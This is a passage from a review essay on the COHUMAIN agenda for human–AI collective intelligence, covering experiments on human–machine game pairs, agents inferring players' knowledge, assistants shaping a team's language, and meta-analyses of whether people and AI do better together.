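$$C(p) = p(A) \times p(B) - p(AB)$$

Here $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ are the shares of balls that the two players miss when playing separately, and $p(AB)$ is the share they miss as a pair. The product $p(A)p(B)$ is the expected miss rate if the players act independently and a ball gets through only when both miss it. Suppose two players miss 40% and 50% alone, so the expected rate is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If they miss 35% together, the score is 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15, which means they did worse together than their separate performances predict. A positive score would mean they did better.

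Every type of pair scored below zero under both team instructions. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the players' interactions limited what the pairs could achieve. The benchmark is severe, however, because it assumes every ball has two independent chances of being hit, while players who sensibly divide the screen give most balls only one. The researchers also used a more intuitive measure, estimating how many balls each player or pair could keep up with while missing 40%. Collaborating human pairs still managed about one ball fewer than the combined total for two people playing alone.

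The comparison between the two kinds of pair is more informative, since the same benchmark applies to both. Human pairs had a miss rate 5.2 percentage points lower than human–machine pairs, although the difference was not significant at the lowest workload. Human pairs also gained much more from collaborating, with a miss rate 5.3 points lower than when they competed. For human–machine pairs the difference was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant, although collaboration had a slight advantage on the capacity measure.

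Paddle movements suggest how people achieved this. A companion analysis, *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams* (Hedley, Bennett and colleagues, 2023), found that human players were further apart when they collaborated than when they competed. The difference was 12% of the screen's width, compared with only 3% in human–machine pairs. Collaborating humans also moved less in step with each other than competing ones, but instructions to collaborate or compete made no significant difference to how often human–machine pairs moved closely in step. Hedley and colleagues suggest that less synchronised players do better because they cover for each other and do not duplicate each other's mistakes.

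The University of Newcastle's *The best team player*, a news item about the research, credits human players with "better intuition to understand their partner". Bennett and colleagues measured misses, responses to signals and paddle positions, and inferred from these that human pairs shared a strategy. They did not measure intuition or what players understood. People in the mixed pairs may have been just as perceptive, but their machine partners could not join in a plan. Two of the three machines did not respond to the human's position, and the third avoided it with no measurable benefit.

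Bennett and colleagues also consider that people may have made less effort to cooperate with a machine. Performance did not differ between participants who knew that their partner was an algorithm and those told only that they would play with "another player". This is some evidence against simple prejudice, though people in the second group may have guessed that their partner was a machine. The researchers also recruited participants for the human–machine and human–human pairs separately, and those paired with machines were on average seven years older. The capacity measure partly corrects for such differences by comparing each pair's performance with its members' solo play.

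Bennett and colleagues had predicted that collaboration would beat competition, although the news item calls the result surprising. The advantage was clear only for human pairs. The researchers expect that machines able to form a strategy for the whole game, and update it as their partner acts, might close the gap. Their experiment cannot test this because none of the 2023 machines had this ability.

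### Predicting what a player knows and will do

To join in a plan, a machine has to infer what its partner knows and intends. *Establishing Human Observer Criterion in Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence Agents* (Huang, Freeman and colleagues, 2023) compared how well machines and people make such inferences. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the work. Six research institutions each built an agent to observe a search-and-rescue game in Minecraft, and three of the agents performed tasks that the researchers could compare directly with human judgments.

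The 57 players worked alone, not in teams of three as in Lebiere and colleagues' study, and each completed three ten-minute missions. Green victims were worth 10 points and yellow ones 30, but yellow victims took twice as long to rescue and died after five minutes. One group learned about this trade-off and about a device that beeped once or twice outside a room to show which kind of victim was inside. A second group learned only about the trade-off, and a third learned about neither. The first group averaged 398 points a mission, compared with 342 for the third.

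Observers had to infer four times per mission which lessons a player had received, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. They also had to predict whether the player would rescue or skip each victim that came into view. The human observers were three graduate students who had worked on the project for more than six months. Huang and colleagues scored everyone against the players' actual training and actions, which gave these results:

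| | Inferring the player's training | Predicting the next rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers (average) | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Agent 3 | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| Agent 6 | 64% | 76% |
| Agent 7 | 80% | 96% |

Every agent beat the human average on both tasks, and Agent 7 did best on each. Agent 3 was better than Agent 6 at inferring training but worse at predicting rescues, so skill at one task did not guarantee skill at the other. The smallest lead over the human average was Agent 6's at inferring training, where it scored 64%, slightly below the 65.8% scored by the best of the three students.

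The human observers worked under worse conditions than the agents. They watched video without replaying it, and any victim they overlooked counted as a wrong prediction. The agents received timed records of every event, along with survey answers. Their developers could also use the experiment's data to design and train them, so the agents might have predicted new players less accurately. Each team reported its own agent's accuracy. Because of these differences, comparing the accuracy figures does not isolate social understanding.

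The human observers heard players state which type of victim they would save next, and Huang and colleagues think this sometimes misled the observers. A player might say they would save a yellow victim but then stop for a green one because blocked hallways would make it hard to come back. The agents relied mainly on what players did. In Ana and Ben's office, an agent that learns from their edits might predict what they do next better than a colleague who remembers what they said in the meeting. The colleague may still understand their goals better, but the experiment did not test that.

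The agents were specialised statistical systems, including neural networks trained on sequences of actions and a Bayesian network that updated its estimates over time. Huang and colleagues measured how well the agents modelled players. The agents did not advise anyone, and the study did not measure whether their models of players helped a team.

### Human teams and hostile machines

Ordinary teams depend on such inferences too, including people's inferences about themselves. In *Self-beliefs, Transactive Memory Systems, and Collective Identification in Teams*, Aggarwal, Cuconato and colleagues (2023) followed 78 teams over time to study how members' beliefs about themselves combine with their teammates' views of them to shape the team's transactive memory and its members' attachment to the team.

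This adds to the transactive model, in which metamemory mainly means knowing what other people know. If Ben underrates his own grasp of transport law, he may not offer to answer a legal question even though Ana would trust his answer, and the group then fails to use knowledge it has. A similar problem arises if a machine teammate describes its own abilities inaccurately. Aggarwal and colleagues' evidence about human–AI teams comes from interviews with industry experts, so it can suggest what designers should attend to, but it does not measure how a machine changes a team's memory.

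In *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems*, Brinkmann, Cebrian and Pescetelli consider cases where people and machines are not on the same side. Governments and companies can use AI to anticipate what people will do, while protest movements often depend on scattered activists with no central leader. The researchers simulate this kind of conflict with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error at the same time. They ask how decentralised agents can adapt together when they compete with a central algorithm that tries to predict them.

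This is a useful addition to an agenda that mostly discusses teammates, because the abilities that make a good teammate are also useful to an opponent. An agent that predicts people's next moves can help a rescuer, but it can also help the police anticipate what a protester will do. As with Gupta's simulation, though, establishing that people adapt in the same way would require observing real groups.

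### Coverage of the four problems

Most of this evidence concerns how members of a group perceive one another. Zhao and colleagues' guide estimates what a player knows, which is part of the third core problem (P3). Huang and colleagues' agents do the same when they infer a player's training, and they address goals and intentions (P1) when they predict the next rescue. Lebiere and colleagues also work mainly on P1, and they hope their models will let assistants recommend actions or prevent mistakes. In all three cases the machine models the person, but nobody measures whether the person forms an accurate picture of the machine.

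Bennett and colleagues' study comes closest to addressing the problem of coordinating work efficiently (P4), since its players had to divide a screen without talking. Aggarwal and colleagues' work on transactive memory is relevant to both P3 and P4, the two problems that concern knowledge and skill, because Gupta and colleagues present transactive memory as an answer to both.

The choice of joint priorities (P2) receives the least attention. The researchers fixed the goal of every game in advance, and when Bennett and colleagues wanted competition, they told people to compete. No player could persuade a machine to pursue a different goal. Brinkmann and colleagues study opposed interests, but as a contest between a predictor and those it predicts rather than as a negotiation. This gap is awkward because Evans and colleagues' objection to "collaboration" depends on who sets a machine's ends.

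None of these experiments measures collective intelligence as Gupta and colleagues define it, whether across many kinds of task or in a changing environment. Zhao and colleagues used two maps of one rescue game, and Huang and colleagues used three maps of another, with each player working alone. Aggarwal and colleagues followed teams over time, but they set out to explain memory and attachment, which they think have implications for collective intelligence.

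Bennett and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a changing environment because it varied the workload. Across all pairs, the performance loss from teamwork was largest with three balls per player and smaller with one, six or nine, so results at one level of difficulty did not predict results at another, even within a single game. A pair that copes well with nine balls might still be poor at planning, bargaining or brainstorming, which all involve talking to a partner.

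## How later research has cited, used and tested the agenda

Since 2023, some researchers have cited Gupta and colleagues in passing for findings about trust. Others, including Gonzalez and Woolley themselves, have based a new framework on the agenda. Experiments designed to test the agenda directly are hard to find, and the most relevant evidence comes from researchers who do not cite it.

### From passing reference to framework

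Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, cite the 2023 paper several times but use little of its theory. They cite it for the claims that trust is pivotal in groups of people and machines, that a humanlike appearance impresses users only briefly, and that people and machines need to model each other's minds. These points come from the paper's review of earlier research. Cui and Yasseri do not take up its four core problems, and they credit the three transactive systems to a chapter by Woolley, Gupta and Glikson.

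Cui and Yasseri's own model is a network with a cognition layer for mental processes, an information layer for messages and a physical layer for tangible interactions. People and AI agents are points in the network, and activity in one layer can trigger activity in another. Cui and Yasseri apply the model to the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in US share prices. Trading algorithms reacted to market signals, data feeds connected them, and one large sell order set off a cascade of automatic trades.

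This approach is attractive because network scientists already know a good deal about how layered systems fail and recover. But Cui and Yasseri concede that the links in the cognition layer are hard to determine. COHUMAIN is about those links, so their model could incorporate a theory of shared thinking but does not provide one.

They also raise a problem that the 2023 table of "members" does not address. If several agents run on the same language model, it is unclear whether a group has gained several members or one. Ana and Ben might ask three agents about a point of transport law and, in effect, get the same opinion three times.

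*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, February 2026) makes much fuller use of the agenda. The paper presents no new data, but it describes its framework as "grounded in recent work on collective intelligence" and cites the COHUMAIN proposal as that work. Woolley is one of the eight authors, so the paper is also a first-hand account of her current views.

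Gonzalez and colleagues keep memory, attention and reasoning as the three functions of a team. They also keep most of the jobs proposed for AI in the 2023 paper, such as tracking who knows what, monitoring workload and prompting members to clarify their goals. But they replace collective intelligence as the standard of success with *complementarity*, which a team achieves when people and AI together outperform both people alone and AI alone. Researchers can measure complementarity with a single task, which makes it a more practical but narrower goal. A team might assess loans better than either its officers or its software could alone and still perform poorly at every other task.

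The 2026 paper drops instance-based learning, machine theory of mind and the table of four problems from the original theory, along with the ambition of building a sociocognitive architecture. It offers design principles instead: defining the goals, building shared records, directing attention, dividing the roles, and training and evaluating the team. Designers will find these easier to use, but it is hard to see what result would prove them wrong.

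Work on cognitive models, one half of the 2023 theory, is now developing partly apart from the other half. In a July 2026 talk, *Designing Complementary Intelligence*, Gonzalez (2026) argued that such models can help design AI that works well with people, as well as explain behaviour. *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, an article of the same year, proposes ways to connect "cognitive AI", which models how people perceive, learn and decide, with "machine AI", which gets its performance from optimisation on large amounts of data. One way is to align the internal representations of people and machines.

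The main addition is governance. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that an AI system can apply rules consistently and log every step, but cannot bear responsibility. They want humans to set the goals, approve consequential decisions and decide in advance when the system must hand a case to a person. In their loan example, software scores the risk, while officers judge borderline applications and explain the outcome to applicants.

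This partly answers Evans and colleagues' objection to "collaboration", because it no longer treats the machine as one of the parties negotiating priorities. But it doesn't specify which humans are in charge. A loan officer, for example, may have full authority over borderline cases but no say in the criteria that make a case borderline.

The new framework is weaker than the old agenda in two ways. Its discussion of trust mostly covers reliability, transparency and the user's experience, and leaves out benevolence, which Gupta and colleagues had wanted researchers to study. Gonzalez and colleagues also recommend shared dashboards and systems that map expertise, without discussing Gupta and Woolley's finding that such a dashboard harmed small teams. They do say that these maps can help dispersed teams whose members cannot easily see each other's work, as the theory predicts.

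In their section on team composition, they warn that teams can have less trust and weaker shared knowledge when humans are in the minority. The 2023 paper did not include this warning. Such teams are now plausible. According to *If everybody is thinking alike, somebody isn’t thinking!*, a blog post by the consultancy PolymathMind, McKinsey announced in early 2026 that its workforce consisted of 40,000 people and 25,000 AI agents, although most of the agents did fairly routine work such as retrieving documents.

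The framework's list of human and machine strengths may soon be out of date because it describes current abilities. Gonzalez and colleagues give people the advantage in open-ended strategic tasks and in spotting novel cases, but better models could change that. The argument from accountability is more durable, because the council will still want a person to answer for Ana and Ben's report however well an agent drafts it.

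The agenda may increasingly spread through its successor, the 2026 paper, which other researchers have begun to cite, for example in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026). Some of the agenda's ideas are also widely shared by now. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, likewise treats a shared understanding of tasks and goals as central to human–AI teams, and extends the subject to robots, which add problems of physical safety and spatial coordination.

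### An alternative through multi-agent learning

In a 2025 opinion piece in *PNAS*, an international group that includes the computer scientist Tom Lenaerts proposed a different way to build a science of groups of humans and machines, calling for a new discipline of collective, cooperative intelligence. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Lenaerts is a professor, the proposal starts from the premise that nobody properly understands how cooperation arises spontaneously and survives in complex environments.

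The group wants to combine complexity science with multi-agent reinforcement learning. Complexity science explains how patterns emerge in large groups, but its models usually give individuals very simple decision rules. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, individuals can learn. Combining the two might show how changes in individual learning alter the behaviour of a whole population, and how that behaviour then changes what individuals learn.

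Gupta and colleagues make almost the same complaint about separate disciplines and have almost the same plan to link a model of the individual with a model of the group, but the model of the individual differs. An instance-based agent forgets and overweights recent events because people do, whereas a reinforcement learner does so only if its designer builds that in. The instance-based agent is therefore better suited to predicting what Ben will do tomorrow, while reinforcement learning is better for simulating very many agents with conflicting interests.

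COHUMAIN has the least to offer on conflicting interests, because its collection hardly addressed how members choose joint priorities. Lenaerts and his co-authors try to explain cooperation itself and do not assume that members already share a task. The two programmes could well be combined, since one study in the COHUMAIN collection, Brinkmann and colleagues' simulation of activists and a central algorithm, already used multi-agent learning. Both still need evidence that real people behave like the simulated ones.

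### How an assistant changes a team's language and attention

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, provide experimental evidence on a part of the theory that the collection neglected. They cite several of Woolley's papers, including one on collective attention, but not COHUMAIN, so they did not set out to test it. They studied whether an AI assistant changes how people interact with one another, as well as with the assistant.

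In their first experiment, 97 people, most of them students, used ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) to answer five customer complaints. The researchers randomly gave each person a version with hidden instructions to be either warm or formal, which changed its vocabulary. For instance, 35 people saw the word "sorry" in the warm version's responses, but only three saw it in the formal version's. Each participant then talked about the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

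People discussing the same complaints will inevitably repeat some of the chatbot's words, so Riedl and colleagues compared each utterance with the words its speaker had seen and with the words a random person in the other group had seen. The overlap averaged 3.00 words in the first comparison and 2.79 in the second, a small but statistically significant difference (p = .0185). The researchers describe the effect as roughly one additional word in a typical 20-word utterance, but the difference between the averages is only about one word in every five utterances. The interviewer was also not a teammate, and it asked how an imagined customer-service team should work. The result therefore shows that an assistant's language carries over into a later conversation, but not that it carries over into teamwork.

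In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four, 69 people in all, spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Under one rule, a chest had the "octopus curse" if its gems were not touching. An assistant called the Puzzle Master played recorded messages at fixed intervals and could not respond to the teams. The researchers varied whether its messages were helpful and whether its voice sounded human or robotic, with five teams in each of the four combinations.

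After a message from the assistant, the share of mentions in which teams used its term for a main element of the puzzle rose by about 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 points with a helpful, human-sounding assistant. Teams with an unhelpful assistant adopted its terms for minor elements but not for the main ones. Teams also talked significantly more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned than at other times.

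The assistant had these effects even though 77% of participants did not regard it as part of the team and most did not trust it. Riedl and colleagues conclude that its influence was largely implicit. A simpler explanation for the effect on attention is that a hint about the octopus rule gives people a good reason to discuss it. The researchers accept that printed instructions would probably have a similar effect. Every team had the assistant, and none received the same messages from someone introduced as a person, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect depended on AI.

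The results on cohesion are intriguing but much less secure. Judging by pronoun use, teams with an unhelpful, robotic-sounding assistant were the most cohesive, while those with an unhelpful, human-sounding one rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people can unite against an obviously artificial outsider but find it harder to exclude one that sounds human. With five teams in each condition, a couple of talkative teams could have produced this pattern. A survey also found that agreement about strategy differed between conditions, but the test treated the 69 participants as independent, although they worked in 20 teams.

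Riedl and colleagues measured what teams talked about, not whether members knew how busy the others were, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the theory of transactive attention. But they show a problem for the AI teammate that Gupta and colleagues hoped would manage a group's attention. Each message it sends redirects that attention, even when the message is useless, so an agent meant to protect people from distraction has to take its own interruptions into account.

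The experiment also provides some evidence for Gupta and colleagues' warning about one-directional shaping. The Puzzle Master is an extreme case because it changed the teams' vocabulary and topics while they could not influence it at all. Suppose Ana and Ben's agent always calls closing a bus route "rationalisation". If they start using the word in meetings where the agent is absent, Ana's recommendation will sound reasonable before Ben can argue against it. An audit trail could not record this change as a decision, because neither of them will have made one.

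### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had already tested the standard that Gonzalez and colleagues adopted in 2026 on a large scale. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). PolymathMind quotes Thomas Malone, who also co-wrote the 2010 paper on collective intelligence, as calling this "our most surprising finding".

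A combination can fail this test and still help the person in it. Suppose Ben alone would catch 70% of the legal errors in a draft, the agent alone would catch 90%, and the two together catch 85%. Ben does better with the agent's help, but the agent would have caught more errors without him. In the experiments, combinations tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

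Results also varied by type of task, with combinations showing losses on decision tasks and doing significantly better on content-creation tasks. This fits poorly with the 2026 framework, which is explicitly about decisions. Gonzalez and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that mixed teams can have an advantage if people know when to rely on the AI, and they name classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty as the "sweet spot" for teaming. Some individual experiments of this kind did show gains, but the average effect for decision tasks was a loss.

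The experiments all date from before mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people perform with current models. But they give reason to doubt that better models will solve the problem. As AI improves, it will more often outperform the people it works with, and in the experiments, the combinations did worse than AI alone when this was the case. If this pattern holds, complementarity will become rarer even as the quality of the work improves.

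*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) reported a more hopeful result. Large language models outperform people at predicting the outcomes of neuroscience studies, but adding human judgments still improved on the models' accuracy. This works only if each party's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right and people and models find different cases difficult. A person who is usually less accurate can then still determine the combined answer when the model is unsure.

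In that study, however, a statistical formula combined the judgments. The people and the models did not discuss anything, divide up the work or learn whom to ask. The result shows that people can add something to a stronger machine, so the losses in the meta-analysis look more like a failure of coordination than a lack of human knowledge. That is encouraging for COHUMAIN, whose subject is coordination. The formula is also a demanding benchmark, because a team with well-developed transactive systems should do at least as well as a formula that weights its members' separate answers.

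Some philosophers doubt that the main test should be whether a human–AI team beats the better of the human or the AI working alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats past cases of complementarity as one sign among several that a human–AI process is reliable. Other signs include whether the process stays stable when developers update the system and whether it helps people keep their competence. Stability through updates is close to the half of the 2023 definition that the 2026 framework left out, the ability to keep performing as the environment changes. If the developer replaces the model behind Ana and Ben's agent in the second week, what Ben has learned about when to trust it may no longer apply, and an accuracy score from the first week will not show whether the team can cope with the change.
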